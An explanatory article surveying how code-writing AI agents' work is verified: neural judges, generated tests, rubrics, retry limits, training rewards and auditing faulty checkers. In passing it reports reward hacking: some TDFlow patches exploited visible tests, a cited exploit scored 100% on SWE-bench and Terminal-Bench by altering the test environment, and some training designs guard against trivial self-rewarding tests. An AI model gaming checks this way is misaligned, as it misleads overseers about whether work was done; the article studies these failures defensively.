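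Those figures suggest that the judge didn't rely mainly on the comments. Most of the drop came from removing the rest of the record, which includes the agent's actions and the results of its commands. Some of that is real evidence about the patch. A judge that reads it benefits from code the agent has already run, even though the judge runs nothing itself.

The combined method uses each approach to cover for the other. The judge first discards all but its highest-rated patches. Among the rest, the method chooses the patch that passes the most tests, and the judge's score, which lies between 0 and 1, breaks any ties. Suppose these are three of the patches:

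| Patch | Judge's score | Tests passed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 8 | chosen |
| B | 0.75 | 8 | loses the tie |
| C | 0.10 | 9 | discarded by the judge |

Tests alone would have chosen patch C. The judge prevented a mistake if patch C's ninth pass came from a toxic test, but caused one if the patch was correct. On balance the filter helped, since removing it lowered the result from 51.0% to 49.8%.

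The generated tests account for less than half of the gain from combining the test method with the judge, because the method also ran the projects' existing regression tests. Adding only the existing tests to the judge raised the share of issues solved from 42.9% to 47.4%, and adding the generated tests as well raised it to 51.0%.

The quality and number of generated tests still mattered. Replacing them with tests from Agentless, an earlier system without a specially trained tester, lowered the result to 48.8%. Extra tests could also help more than extra patches. Going from 16 to 21 attempts at each repair raised the result from 47.6% to 48.4%, while adding five rounds of test writing instead raised it to 49.3%. Writing tests also usually took less compute than writing patches.

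### The case for neural judges

Later work on the same issues has been more favourable to neural judges. A judge can detect that a patch fixes only a symptom, or accept an unusual solution that a badly written test would reject. *Verification Limits Code LLM Training* (2025) tries judges as filters for training data because they can accept such solutions.

Shum and colleagues trained a judge called SWE-RM on records of many agents' attempts. They compared it with earlier judges and with systems that generate tests, giving each method 32 attempts per issue to choose from.

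| Agent's model | One attempt | Best test-based method | Best earlier judge | SWE-RM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder-Flash | 51.6% | 54.6% | 53.2% | 62.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Max | 67.0% | 67.6% | 66.2% | 74.6% |

The earlier judges performed about as well as tests, as in the previous study, but SWE-RM beat the best test-based method by about 7 points with both models. One reason is that SWE-RM could read much longer records. A judge limited to 32,000 tokens, the usual limit for earlier judges, could score only 12.5% of the attempts and solved 67.4% of issues with Qwen3-Coder-Max. With a limit of 256,000 tokens, it could score every attempt and solved 74.4%.

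The amount of training data also mattered. Judges trained on fewer than 5,000 attempts sometimes did worse when they had more candidates to choose from, because a single bad patch with a mistakenly high score could be selected.

SWE-RM doesn't run tests when it gives a verdict, but the researchers labelled each of its training examples by running tests that came with the issue. It therefore learned to predict test results, and it may have learned some of the tests' mistakes too. The comparison also doesn't show that verdicts are better than tests when equal effort goes into both, because SWE-RM had a great deal of special training and the test-writing systems were built by other groups.

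*Agentic Rubrics as Contextual Verifiers for SWE Agents* (Raghavendra, Gunjal and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to a controlled comparison. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had up to 30 turns to explore each project and write either a file of tests or a *rubric*, a list of requirements for a good repair. GPT-5 then marked each patch against the rubric, while a computer ran the tests. Both methods chose from the same 16 patches.

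A rubric might require a patch to handle an empty list, leave unrelated files alone and keep an existing function's interface. Each requirement has a weight *w* from 1 to 3, and GPT-5 gives it a mark *s* of 1 if the patch meets it and 0 if not. The score is the weighted share of requirements met:

**score = Σ *w·s* / Σ *w***

If a patch meets two requirements with weight 3 each and misses one with weight 1, it scores 6/7, or about 0.86. A small fault lowers the score but doesn't get the patch rejected outright.

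| Method of choosing a patch | Patches by Qwen3-32B | Patches by Qwen3-Coder |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| Generated tests | 33.6% | 49.0% |
| GPT-5's direct verdict | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| Rubric | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| Perfect selector | 51.4% | 65.6% |

Rubrics beat generated tests by 7.0 points on one set of patches and 5.2 on the other. Even a direct verdict from GPT-5, which saw only the issue and the patch, did slightly better than the tests. The researchers hid the agents' own accounts from the judges, so the judges couldn't have relied on them.

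The comparison is still uneven, because the rubric method used a second strong model, GPT-5, alongside Claude, while the tests had to run without errors and a missing test file scored zero. The description of the test method also mentions only the new tests, not the project's existing ones, which had contributed a lot to the earlier combined result. Using both might have closed some of the gap.

Rubrics can be too strict in much the same way as tests. Raghavendra and colleagues looked at patches that passed the trusted tests but scored below 0.7 on the rubric. GPT-5 reviewed the rubric requirements these patches missed and rated 54% of the objections useful, such as a missed root cause or an untested edge case. It rated the other 46% as having little use, often because the rubric required one particular fix. Because a model made these assessments, the split is only a rough guide.

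A judge can also read code more carefully. In *Agentic Code Reasoning*, Ugare and Chandra (2026) asked Claude Opus 4.5 whether two patches would produce the same test results, without letting it run the project. In the stricter version, the model had to state what each patch changed, trace what would happen in each test and support its conclusion with evidence from the code.

One pair of Django patches was meant to print the last two digits of a year. One of them called `format(476, "04d")`. Under the ordinary prompt, the judge treated this as Python's built-in `format` and labeled the patches equivalent. Under the stricter prompt, it identified that the file defined its own `format`, which expected a date instead of a number, so the patch would crash. Running the patch on a date in the year 476 would also have exposed the crash.

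On 170 pairs of patches chosen to be difficult, the stricter prompt raised accuracy from 78.2% to 88.8%, using nearly three times as many steps. Most of the improvement came from recognising equivalent patches. The remaining errors often involved a difference the model had failed to trace. In a second experiment, the model predicted with 93.0% accuracy whether each of 200 patches written by an agent was correct.

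In the second result, the judge could read a correct reference patch and the code of the trusted tests, which a developer with a new problem wouldn't have. Someone who did have them could usually run the tests. The method is meant for cases where setting up a project to run would cost too much, such as when a company training a model needs verdicts on thousands of patches. The result shows that a strong model can predict test outcomes well, but it doesn't show how that compares with generating new tests.

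Shum and colleagues also combined test results with scores from a judge, SWE-RM, during training. An agent that learned from both solved 54.8% of issues on a single attempt, compared with 51.8% for one that learned from test results alone. When a group of attempts had all passed or all failed the tests, the judge's scores could still distinguish between them. The tests came with the training data, so the gain shows the value of combining a judge with existing tests, not newly generated ones.

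### Checking work in desktop software

An agent that uses desktop software changes files such as spreadsheets, photo libraries and settings. A neural judge can evaluate the work from screenshots, while a program can read the changed files directly.

Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *OpenComputer*, compared coded checks with a neural judge on 120 completed tasks, using human verdicts as the standard. The coded checks agreed with the human verdicts on 113 tasks and the neural judge on 95. Both used the same list of requirements for each task. The gap was narrower on individual requirements, where the coded checks agreed 97.3% of the time and the judge 92.2%. A task can have several requirements, and one wrong verdict is enough to change the overall result.

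In one task, an agent had to put "alpha" and "beta" in two neighbouring spreadsheet cells, but typed both words into one. The result looked almost right in a screenshot, but a program that reads the cells finds the mistake immediately.

An AI agent generated these checkers by writing a set of inspection tools for each of 33 applications, testing them on the real software and repairing those that failed. To improve them further, the system compared their verdicts with a neural judge's on a series of practice tasks and investigated each disagreement. If the check was at fault, the system could change its code but not the record of the task or the expected outcome.

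One practice task asked an agent to add a tag to three photographs in darktable, a photo editor. The agent did so, but the check looked for the tags in the wrong database and marked four of the ten requirements as failed. The judge had seen the tags on the screen, and its disagreement with the check led the system to find the error. The corrected check marked all ten requirements as passed.

The checks and the judge disagreed on 159 of 450 practice tasks. The system attributed 76 of these disagreements to faulty checks and repaired 68 of them. On the 120 tasks with human verdicts, the repairs raised the checks' agreement with people from 85.2% to 94.1%. The judge agreed with people on 79.2%, so the checks were more reliable even before the repairs, but more than half of their final lead came from repairs that the judge had prompted.

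The comparison favours code in two ways. First, the judge worked from the agent's actions and a selection of screenshots, so it had less information than a program that could inspect the application. A judge with access to the same files might have done better. Second, Wei and colleagues left out 17 tasks with requirements that code couldn't fully check, such as whether an arrow in a diagram visibly connects two boxes. A judge that can see the picture may be the only option for such tasks. The agreement figures also count false acceptances and false rejections together, so readers can't tell which mistake each method made more often.

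### Results by type of task

The margins below are in percentage points and aren't comparable between rows because the studies measured different things. The last column shows whether using both methods did better than using one. A dash means that row compares only the separate methods.

| Task | What was compared | Which did better | Margin | Did combining help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Puzzles and planning (Stechly and colleagues) | Exact checkers and GPT-4's verdict on its own answers | Exact checkers | Large on most problems | – |
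| Text with precise requirements (Su and colleagues) | A system with code checks and a plain neural judge, both using GPT-4.1 | Code checks | 26 (F1 score) | Yes, the system used code for exact requirements and a model for the rest |
| Short programs (Ficek and colleagues) | The best generated tests and the best reward models | Tests | 11 on HumanEval, 5 on MBPP | – |
| Short programs, models of equal size (Ficek and colleagues) | Tests by Qwen2.5-Coder-32B and the reward model AceCodeRM-32B | Mixed | Tests by 2 on HumanEval, reward model by 6 on MBPP | – |
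| Software repairs, 2025 (Jain and colleagues) | Generated and existing tests, and a trained judge | About equal | 1 | Yes, by 7 over the better method |
| Software repairs, specially trained judge (Shum and colleagues) | SWE-RM and the best test-based method | Judge | 7 | Yes, by 3 over tests alone when used in training |
| Software repairs, same patches (Raghavendra and colleagues) | Rubrics and tests, both written by Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Rubrics | 5 to 7 | – |
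| Desktop software (Wei and colleagues) | Generated checks and a judge that used screenshots | Generated checks | 15 | Yes, the judge's verdicts helped to correct the checks |

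## Do generated tests lead to better final results?

Generated tests can improve final results, but judging a candidate answer accurately doesn't guarantee a better final answer. The checker's errors limit how much it helps to retry until a candidate passes. Telling agents to write more or fewer tests has made no clear difference to how many software issues they solve. Training with generated tests has improved models, although the clearest gains come from systems that also had trusted tests or known solutions.

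### Does retrying make a PASS more reliable?

The table uses the example checker from the first section, which has a TPR of 70% and a TNR of 95%, and a model that is right a tenth of the time. The model tries again whenever the checker returns FAIL. These rates are assumed to stay the same, and the attempts are assumed to be independent.

| Attempts allowed | A correct answer passes | An incorrect answer passes | Nothing passes |
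|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.0% | 4.5% | 88.5% |
| 5 | 27.8% | 17.9% | 54.3% |
| 10 | 42.9% | 27.6% | 29.5% |
| 20 | 55.6% | 35.7% | 8.7% |
| 50 | 60.7% | 39.0% | 0.2% |

More attempts make it more likely that an answer will pass. But in every row, only about 61% of the passing answers are correct, because a failed attempt doesn't improve the next one. The model therefore can't solve more than about 61% of such tasks this way, no matter how many attempts it makes.

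Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the general formula. If *a* is the chance that an attempt is correct and passes, and *s* is the chance that it passes at all, then the chance of ending up with a correct answer after *N* attempts is:

**(*a* / *s*) × (1 − (1 − *s*)ᴺ)**

The second factor approaches 1 as *N* grows. The first is the precision of a PASS, which doesn't depend on *N*.

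The argument comes from Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They used the original, human-written tests of HumanEval and MBPP as the checker, and the stricter versions of both benchmarks to decide which programs were correct. One program that was supposed to return the positive numbers in a list also turned decimals into whole numbers, but it passed the original tests because they contained only whole numbers.

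Programs that passed were more often incorrect when they came from weaker models. For some of these models, even the passing programs were correct less often than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, so no number of retries would let them match its accuracy.

False rejections do less harm here. They only add attempts if the checker never accepts an incorrect candidate, but if it sometimes does, they lower the ceiling too. Halving the example checker's TPR to 35% lowers the ceiling from 61% to 44%.

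Retrying is useless if the checker rejects every correct candidate for a task. Stroebl and colleagues weren't sure whether this happens in practice, but some generated checkers in VerifierBench, described earlier, do reject every candidate.

### Why do later attempts carry more risk?

Real tasks differ in difficulty, so the accuracy of passing answers can fall as attempts continue. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the tasks and 1% of the time on the other half, with the same checker. On the first attempt, 92% of passing answers are correct, because most of them come from the easy tasks. The easy tasks soon have passing answers, so later passing answers come mainly from the hard tasks, where only 12% are correct. With unlimited attempts, every task gets a passing answer, but only 56% are correct.

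Retrying still raises the share of tasks with a correct answer from 32% to 56%, but it also raises the share with an incorrect answer from 3% to 44%. Whether retrying is worthwhile depends on how harmful a wrong answer would be.

Stroebl and colleagues tested several penalties for wrong answers on HumanEval, with no penalty for the attempts themselves. When a wrong answer lost four times as much as a right one gained, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four models they plotted. At higher penalties, making no attempts was sometimes best. For some models, including Code Llama, errors built up more slowly, so more attempts were worthwhile when the penalty was low.

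In October 2026, Iyengar tested these ideas on more models, using published programs and running another 80,403 contest programs. The share of incorrect programs that passed HumanEval's original tests rose from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, a weak model, to 31% for GPT-4o. This is consistent with the earlier finding that weaker models are less reliable after a PASS, because stronger models make fewer mistakes as well as subtler ones. If a strong model is right 90% of the time and 31% of its incorrect programs pass, only about 3% of its passing programs are wrong. If a weak model is right 10% of the time and 1.5% of its incorrect programs pass, about 12% of its passing programs are wrong.

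The ceiling mattered most when the checker regularly accepted incorrect programs. In simulations with such a checker, a forecast that assumed steady improvement was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points over up to 8,192 attempts, while Iyengar's method was off by 1.9. With the real contest tests, which rarely accepted incorrect programs, the two forecasts were off by 2.8 and 2.1 points, respectively.

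A strict checker can also make results worse if there are too few attempts. In software repair, a neural judge that filtered single attempts lowered the share of issues solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because it rejected some correct patches and the agent had no second attempt. Iyengar got better results with no filter for one attempt, a lenient filter for two, and a stricter filter for four or more.

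Neither study used generated tests, but the same arithmetic applies to them. Their ceiling could be lower, though, because they also reject correct programs. False rejections may be more common than false acceptances. For example, the audit in *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) found 24 checker defects that caused false rejections and two that caused false acceptances.

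The ceiling also assumes that the model learns nothing from a failure. If a failed test shows the model what to fix, the next attempt may be better. If the model's accuracy rose from 10% to 20%, the precision of the example checker's PASS would rise from 61% to 78%. Agents that test their own code try to improve this way.

### Do agents that write tests solve more issues?

Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), a different group from the CodeT researchers, analysed 5,000 agent runs on SWE-bench Verified in *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents*. Six models attempted all 500 issues using the same simple software, which let them run commands and included brief advice to test edge cases.

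| Model | Tasks on which it wrote test files | Issues solved |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 83.6% | 74.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 62.0% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 2.4% | 71.8% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 97.6% | 63.4% |
| MiniMax M2 | 98.6% | 61.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | 88.4% | 60.0% |

GPT-5.2 almost never wrote a test file, yet it solved nearly as many issues as Claude Opus 4.5. The two models that wrote tests most often were among the three that solved the fewest issues. The models differ in many other ways, so these results don't show that tests do harm. Agents that wrote tests ran them an average of 6.5 times per unsolved issue and 4.8 times per solved one, but that may be because agents test more when they are struggling.

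The researchers therefore changed the instructions for four of the models and reran all 500 issues. They told two models to write at least one new test file and the other two not to write any.

| Model | New instruction | Tasks on which it changed as asked | Issues solved before | Issues solved after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 |
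| Kimi K2 Thinking | Don't write tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 Reasoner | Don't write tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 |

None of the differences in final results was statistically significant. Writing tests had a clearer effect on how much text the models processed. GPT-5.2 produced 20% more output when it had to write tests, and Kimi read 49% less text when it couldn't write them.

Testing may still have a small benefit. Kimi's result is compatible with anything from a loss of 6.4 percentage points to a gain of 1.2. Together, the two models that had to stop writing tests solved 91 issues they had previously failed and failed 113 they had previously solved. That gap could be due to chance or to a modest loss from giving up tests. GPT-5.2's total was unchanged because 27 gains offset 27 losses. The study ran each instruction only once per issue, so it can't show how many of these changes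 would have happened anyway.

The experiment also did not compare testing with no testing, because every agent could still run the project's existing tests or type a quick check at the command line. The researchers counted only files with conventional test names, so the 2.4% figure may understate how often GPT-5.2 checked its work.

Many of the test files also weren't checkers in the sense used here. In the five models that wrote enough tests to compare, print statements outnumbered assertions by about five to one. A line such as `print(result)` shows the model its program's output, but the model still has to judge whether that output is right.

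### What changes when people write the tests?

An agent's own test can show what its code does but, unlike a test written by someone else, can't give the agent new information about what the user wants. *TDFlow* (Han, Maddikayala et al., 2025) presents a system that starts from failing tests and tries to make them pass. One agent reads the tests and the code and proposes a patch. If some tests still fail, other agents investigate each failure with a debugger and write reports, which the first agent uses to propose a new patch. This can continue for up to ten rounds.

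TDFlow solved 94.3% of the SWE-bench Verified issues when it received human-written tests and 68.0% when it generated its own. Generating tests also raised the cost from $1.01 to $4.12 per issue. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote the tests and GPT-5 did the rest of the work. The researchers couldn't run 45 of the 500 issues in their system.

The gap exaggerates the value of human tests because TDFlow received the tests that the benchmark normally hides and uses to grade patches. For the Django issue described earlier, an agent that could read the test would know that the code had to return "0-0-0", which the bug report didn't mention. The 94.3% therefore measures how well TDFlow satisfies tests it can see, not how often it would satisfy a user. However, three programmers inspected the runs and found only three patches that exploited the tests instead of fixing the problem, and the researchers counted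 these as failures.

Another result gives better evidence about generated tests. With the grading tests hidden, TDFlow solved 93.3% of the issues where every generated test was valid. A valid test fails before the real fix and passes after it. Han and colleagues conclude that it doesn't matter who writes a test as long as it reproduces the fault. They may be right, but a model probably writes valid tests mainly for issues it understands, and it might have solved many of those without tests.

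TDFlow also can't revise a test after writing it, so a test with the wrong expected result misleads the agents in every round. The researchers give this as the main reason TDFlow did worse than other leading systems when it wrote its own tests.

### Choosing examples for training

When tests are used in training, their results affect what the model does on future tasks as well as the current one. The simplest method is to use tests as a filter. One model writes programs, and another learns to imitate those that pass the generated tests.

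*Verification Limits Code LLM Training* compares several filters. The researchers trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on different sets of 70,000 model-written programs, along with a fixed set of other examples. They used three kinds of test suite:

- *Minimal* suites came from the problem description alone.
- *Structured* suites came from a model that also saw a candidate program and the minimal tests, and had to cover edge cases they missed.
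- *Contrastive* suites came from a model that saw several candidates and had to write tests that at least one would fail.

Replacing minimal suites with structured ones raised the trained model's average score on programming benchmarks by 3 percentage points, and contrastive suites added another point. Two neural judges, GPT-4.1 mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, chose programs without running them and did about as well as structured suites and better than minimal ones. The judges and the structured suites had only about a third of their chosen examples in common, so combining them might work better than using either alone.

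Requiring programs to pass two tests instead of one raised the score by 3 points, but requiring three or four lowered it again. The extra tests disproportionately removed programs for hard problems. In a separate experiment, training on more hard problems and fewer easy ones raised the average score by 6 points.

Accepting programs that passed only 60% to 80% of their tests usually worked better than requiring them to pass every test, but this depended on the quality of the tests. On one difficult benchmark, reducing the requirement to 70% raised the score by about a point with structured test suites but lowered it by half a point with minimal ones, which were already too weak to catch many errors.

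The filters were discarding many good programs. Programming experts wrote tests for 300 of the Python examples, and 49% of the programs that had failed the minimal generated tests passed those written by junior experts. But correctness still mattered. When the researchers held the problems constant, a model trained on programs that mostly passed their tests scored 3 points higher than one trained on programs that mostly failed. All these results come from one fairly small model that learned by imitation, so they may not hold for larger models or for training with rewards.

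False acceptances matter more when many answers are sampled for each problem. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026), which is about training models on their own solutions to mathematical problems, explains that a hard problem might produce no passing solution in a few attempts and so stay out of the training data. With many more attempts, a solution is more likely to pass, but a passing solution to a hard problem is more likely to be wrong than one to an easy problem. This is the retry ceiling again, except that the model is then trained on the wrong solutions.

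When the answers are programs, adding generated tests to existing ones can reduce how many incorrect programs pass. *Reinforcement Learning for Code Optimization* (2026) reports that this lowered the average share of incorrect programs that passed from 8.27% to 2.11% across 257 problems. On one problem, the extra tests rejected 26 incorrect programs, but also three that had previously counted as correct.

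### Training one model to write code and tests

*Reinforcement learning* uses test results as a score, or *reward*. A model writes several programs, and training makes it more likely to write programs like the ones that scored well. The same method can train a model to write tests, but rewarding it only for not rejecting correct programs encourages useless tests, because a test that accepts everything never rejects a correct program.

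CURE, described in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025), scores each generated test by comparing its results on correct and incorrect programs. For every problem, one model writes 16 programs and 16 tests. CURE uses trusted tests to determine which programs are correct. If all the correct programs pass a generated test, the test earns one point for each incorrect program that fails it. If any correct program fails it, the test loses one point for each incorrect program that passes.

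Suppose ten of the programs for `best_run` are correct and six return 0 for lists of negative numbers. Four possible tests would score as follows:

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Incorrect programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| `best_run([-3, -1, -2]) == -1` | 10 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 6 |
| `best_run([1, 2, 3]) == 6` | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 | 0 |
| `best_run([4, -9, 3]) == 7` | 0 of 10 | 0 of 6 | 0 |
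| `best_run([-3, -1, -2]) == 0` | 0 of 10 | 6 of 6 | −6 |

The toxic test gets the lowest reward. A wrong test that every program fails gets the same reward as a valid test that is too easy, because neither helps tell the programs apart.

The scheme follows from a proof about ranking programs by the number of tests they pass. Wang and colleagues show that if a test is more likely to be valid and catch a given incorrect program than to be toxic, enough independent tests will almost certainly rank a correct program above that incorrect one. Otherwise, adding tests gives no such guarantee.

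An experiment compared CURE's reward with a simpler one that gave a point to any test that all the correct programs passed. With the simpler reward, incorrect programs passed 42.2% of the valid tests and 14.7% of the invalid ones. With CURE's reward, they passed 36.5% and 9.1%.

Across five benchmarks, training the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models raised the share of valid tests by an average of 37.8 percentage points. The share of problems solved in one attempt rose by 5.3 points, and the share solved by using 16 tests to pick the best of 16 programs rose by 9.0 points.

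The researchers then had a smaller model, trained in this way, write the tests used to reward a different model. The second model improved about as much as it did with trusted tests. This is good evidence that generated tests can replace human ones as a reward. But the test-writing model had learned from trusted tests, so the process still relied on human work.

In *ReVeal*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained a model to alternate between writing a program and testing it. After each round, the model sees the results and revises both the program and the tests. Trusted tests score the programs, and a generated test is valid if a known correct solution passes it. During training, the system runs only the valid tests on the model's program. New problems have no known solution to check the tests against, so the system runs every test the model writes.

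Wang and colleagues warn that rewarding tests only for validity could encourage easy ones. ReVeal also rewards tests for any improvement in the next program. It doesn't reward the programs for valid tests, because the model could then earn points by writing trivial code.

The share of valid tests rose from about 50% to nearly 90% during training. On LiveCodeBench, the model solved 36.9% of problems with its first program, 39.5% after three turns and 42.4% after 19, although it had trained with at most three turns. A model trained to answer in one turn solved 36.5%.

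Most of ReVeal's gain came from letting the model test and revise its work, and little came from the special rewards for tests. In a comparison using another base model, single-turn training reached 33.9%, ReVeal without the special rewards 37.5%, and full ReVeal 38.0%. Testing and revising also takes more computing than answering once.

Other systems are designed to depend less on trusted tests. *ZeroCoder* (2026) trains a model using only the results of its own programs and tests, but acknowledges that weak tests let incorrect programs earn rewards. *Code-A1* (2026) trains separate models to write code and tests, with opposing goals. For comparison, it also uses one model for both jobs. It hides the program while that model writes tests, because the model could otherwise earn an easy reward by writing trivial tests for its own code.

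### What do a checker's mistakes teach a model?

A false acceptance rewards an error, so the model becomes more likely to repeat it. A false rejection makes the model less likely to write similar correct programs, or removes the program from the training data. A toxic test causes both errors, which moves the model towards the faulty reading of the task.

Chauhan, Rajput and Kosaraju (2026), in *When Can Self-Play Fix a False Belief?*, demonstrated this by training a small model to misread "at most 7" as "fewer than 7", then having it create its own training tasks. For each task, the model wrote a description and a program, and a computer ran the program to get the expected result. The model then answered the task eight times from the description and learned from the answers that matched.

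Running the code didn't correct the misreading, because the code contained it. On all 431 tasks that the researchers could check at the start of one run, the expected result reflected the model's misreading. After three rounds of training, the model was right on at most 3% of questions about the phrase. When a copy of the model without the misreading supplied the expected results, it was right on 23% to 58%.

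Training sometimes failed even when the expected results were correct. The researchers had planted a second error, in which the model counted from zero when asked for, say, the third smallest number. The system learned only from tasks on which between one and seven of the model's eight answers matched the expected result. The model made this error so consistently that its answers almost never matched, so the system discarded nearly all the tasks that could have corrected it. In one run, six rounds of training barely changed the error. A checker that wrongly rejects every answer has the same effect, since it gives the model no successful example to learn from.

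Training could also replace one error with another. As the model learned to include the limit in "at most 7", it increasingly counted the next number above 7 when the list didn't contain a 7. By the third round, it overcounted in 18% to 38% of its answers for such lists. Only 4 of the 10,924 training tasks it had written were of that kind, so very little in its training data could correct the new mistake.

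## How can a generated checker be tested before it is trusted?

A checker is a program, so a developer can test it by running it on candidates whose correct verdicts are known.

Suppose a customer tells an agent, "Cancel booking 17, refund it in full and leave my other bookings alone." The booking cost $40. A model writes this checker, which receives the booking records from before and after the agent's work and a list of the agent's tool calls:

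```python
def check(before, after, calls):
    try:
        old, new = before.pop(17), after.pop(17)
        return (len(calls) == 2
                and new["status"] == "canceled"
                and new["refunds"][0] >= old["price"]
                and len(after) == len(before))
    except Exception:
        return False
```

The code looks reasonable, but it has seven faults.

### One checker, seven faults

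The developer starts by tracing each condition to something the customer asked for. The status check comes from "cancel", the refund check from "refund it in full" and the count of bookings from "leave my other bookings alone". But nothing in the request limits the agent to two tool calls, and an agent that looked up the cancellation policy first would make three, so the developer deletes that condition. The developer should also trace each requirement to a condition, because a requirement with no matching condition leads to false acceptances.

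Next, the developer cancels booking 17 by hand in a test copy of the booking system and runs the checker on the result. The checker returns FAIL because the status is "cancelled" in the system, but the checker tests for "canceled". Comparing the code with the request would not have revealed the mismatch.

The correct candidate used to test a checker should also have the same format as real ones. On a booking-cancellation task in VerifierBench, GPT-5.6 Sol wrote a checker that required the raw text of the tool calls to be valid JSON. The model's own test supplied only calls that had already been parsed, so it never tested that requirement. Yin and colleagues found that the checker rejected all seven correct candidates.

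A single PASS may show only that the checker accepts the solution the author had in mind, so the developer now varies details that the request doesn't specify. The request doesn't say that the refund must be one payment, so splitting it into $25 to a card and $15 to a gift card is also correct. The checker rejects this split because it reads only the first payment, `refunds[0]`. Adding up the payments fixes this. Yin and colleagues recommend such variations, but they haven't tested whether following this advice produces better checkers.

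The developer then writes candidates that each break one requirement. One refunds the money but leaves the booking active, another cancels without a refund, and a third cancels and refunds correctly but also moves booking 18 to a different day. The checker accepts the third candidate because the number of bookings is unchanged, so it needs to compare the other bookings themselves. A candidate that broke two requirements would be less useful, since the checker could reject it for one violation even if it had no condition to catch the other.

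Claude Opus 4.8 made a similar mistake on a VerifierBench task to change the location in a user's profile. Its checker didn't properly confirm that the name and email address stayed the same, and accepted 12 of 18 incorrect candidates.

Mutation testing shows whether the candidates used to test the checker are good enough. The developer changes one condition in the checker and looks for a candidate whose verdict changes. Changing `>=` to `==` in the refund check doesn't change the verdict on any candidate so far, so the developer adds one that refunds $50 to a customer who paid only $40. The original checker accepts this refund and the changed one rejects it, so the change fixes an error in the original.

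Running the checker twice on the same records reveals another fault. A correct candidate passes the first time but fails the second, because `pop` removes booking 17. The developer should also restore the records and repeat the run. A different verdict would then suggest that the result depends on timing or chance.

Finally, suppose the booking system crashes and never saves its final records, so `after` is empty (`None` in Python). Reading it causes an error, `except` catches the error, and the checker returns FAIL without having examined the agent's work. This is the corrected version:

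```python
def check(before, after):
    if after is None:
        return "ERROR"
    old, new = before[17], after.get(17)
    others = [{k: v for k, v in records.items() if k != 17}
              for records in (before, after)]
    passed = (new is not None
              and new["status"] == "cancelled"
              and sum(new["refunds"]) == old["price"]
              and others[0] == others[1])
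    return "PASS" if passed else "FAIL"
```

An agent that deletes booking 17 gets FAIL because it has broken a requirement. Missing records give ERROR, and the software that runs the checker should also report ERROR if the checker crashes or times out. Treating an ERROR as a FAIL can considerably change a checker's measured accuracy. On one Django task with 15 candidates, Kimi K3's checker gave nine correct verdicts and timed out on the other six candidates, five of which were incorrect. Counting each timeout as a FAIL would have raised its score from 9 to 14.

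Incorrect candidates are much easier to obtain than correct ones, which require someone to solve the task. *Veritas* makes incorrect candidates by leaving out an agent's last change to a database, deleting a line from a correct patch or stopping a solution script early. Some of these may still be correct by luck, so a person examines any candidate that gets an unexpected verdict. When *Veritas* generates a new checker, it has no correct candidate to test it on, so it can't detect a checker that rejects everything. It requests one rewrite if the checker crashes or accepts a candidate known to be wrong, such as the untouched starting state.

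### Do checkers made by people pass the same tests?

Yin and colleagues audited the official checkers of established benchmarks with a procedure called Verifier4Verifier before using the benchmarks to build VerifierBench. They built and labelled correct and incorrect candidates for each task, then applied six checks.

| Check | What must be true |
|---|---|
| Replay | The checker's verdict matches the label on every candidate |
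| Repeatability | The verdict stays the same when the checker runs again from the same starting state |
| Provenance | Each recorded verdict belongs to the exact candidate and checker version that produced it |
| Consistent labels | Candidates that look identical to the checker have the same label |
| Trivial baselines | The candidates would expose a checker that accepts everything, rejects everything or accepts only the reference solution |
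| Mutation testing | Changing one condition in the checker changes the verdict on at least one candidate |

When a label and a verdict disagreed, the researchers went back to the task's requirements to decide which was wrong.

The audit removed 45 of the 267 tasks because of faults in the benchmarks. Of these, 35 came from Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks, where the software that read the test reports counted skipped tests as passes. In another Terminal-Bench task, the agent had to stop web pages from running scripts. The checker opened a page in a browser and looked for a pop-up alert. If the browser failed to start, no alert appeared and the candidate passed, whereas the booking checker's last fault turned an error into a FAIL.

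Another Terminal-Bench checker gave opposite verdicts on the same candidate, so the audit removed all 37 of that benchmark's tasks. It also removed five function-calling tasks whose answer keys contradicted their own rules about default values, and three SWE-bench tasks that gave full credit to an empty test report. One fault in one program caused 35 of the 45 removals, so there were far fewer than 45 separate mistakes, but that fault still matters because it affected a widely used benchmark.

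All 222 remaining tasks passed the six checks, but this doesn't prove that their checkers are correct, because a label and a verdict can agree and both be wrong. The researchers also chose the planted changes by hand, with as few as two per task for one benchmark and 11 for another.

A thorough set of candidate solutions for testing a checker needs some designed to cheat, because honest mistakes may not reveal that an agent can manipulate the checker. *Veritas* cites an exploit that scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified, SWE-Bench Pro and Terminal-Bench without solving any tasks. The official checkers ran their tests in an environment that the agent or its patch could change, and then relied on the output.

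Auditing can also lead to repairs. *Benchmarks as Software* (2026) describes how AI agents looked for faulty tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0, collected evidence and proposed fixes. The maintainers reviewed the proposals and released the accepted fixes as version 2.1.

A mutation score also depends on what counts as detecting a planted fault. Kahani and Bagherzadeh (2026), in *Mutation Testing for Multi-Agent Workflows*, planted 1,084 faults in ten multi-agent systems. The best ordinary test suite scored 71.7% at detecting changes in how the agents coordinated, but only 55.9% at detecting forbidden tool calls. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) looks for gaps more directly by giving a model the existing tests and having it try to write a faulty program that passes them. A stricter hidden suite then confirms the fault. Each confirmed program is a false acceptance that the developer can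 add to the set of candidates.

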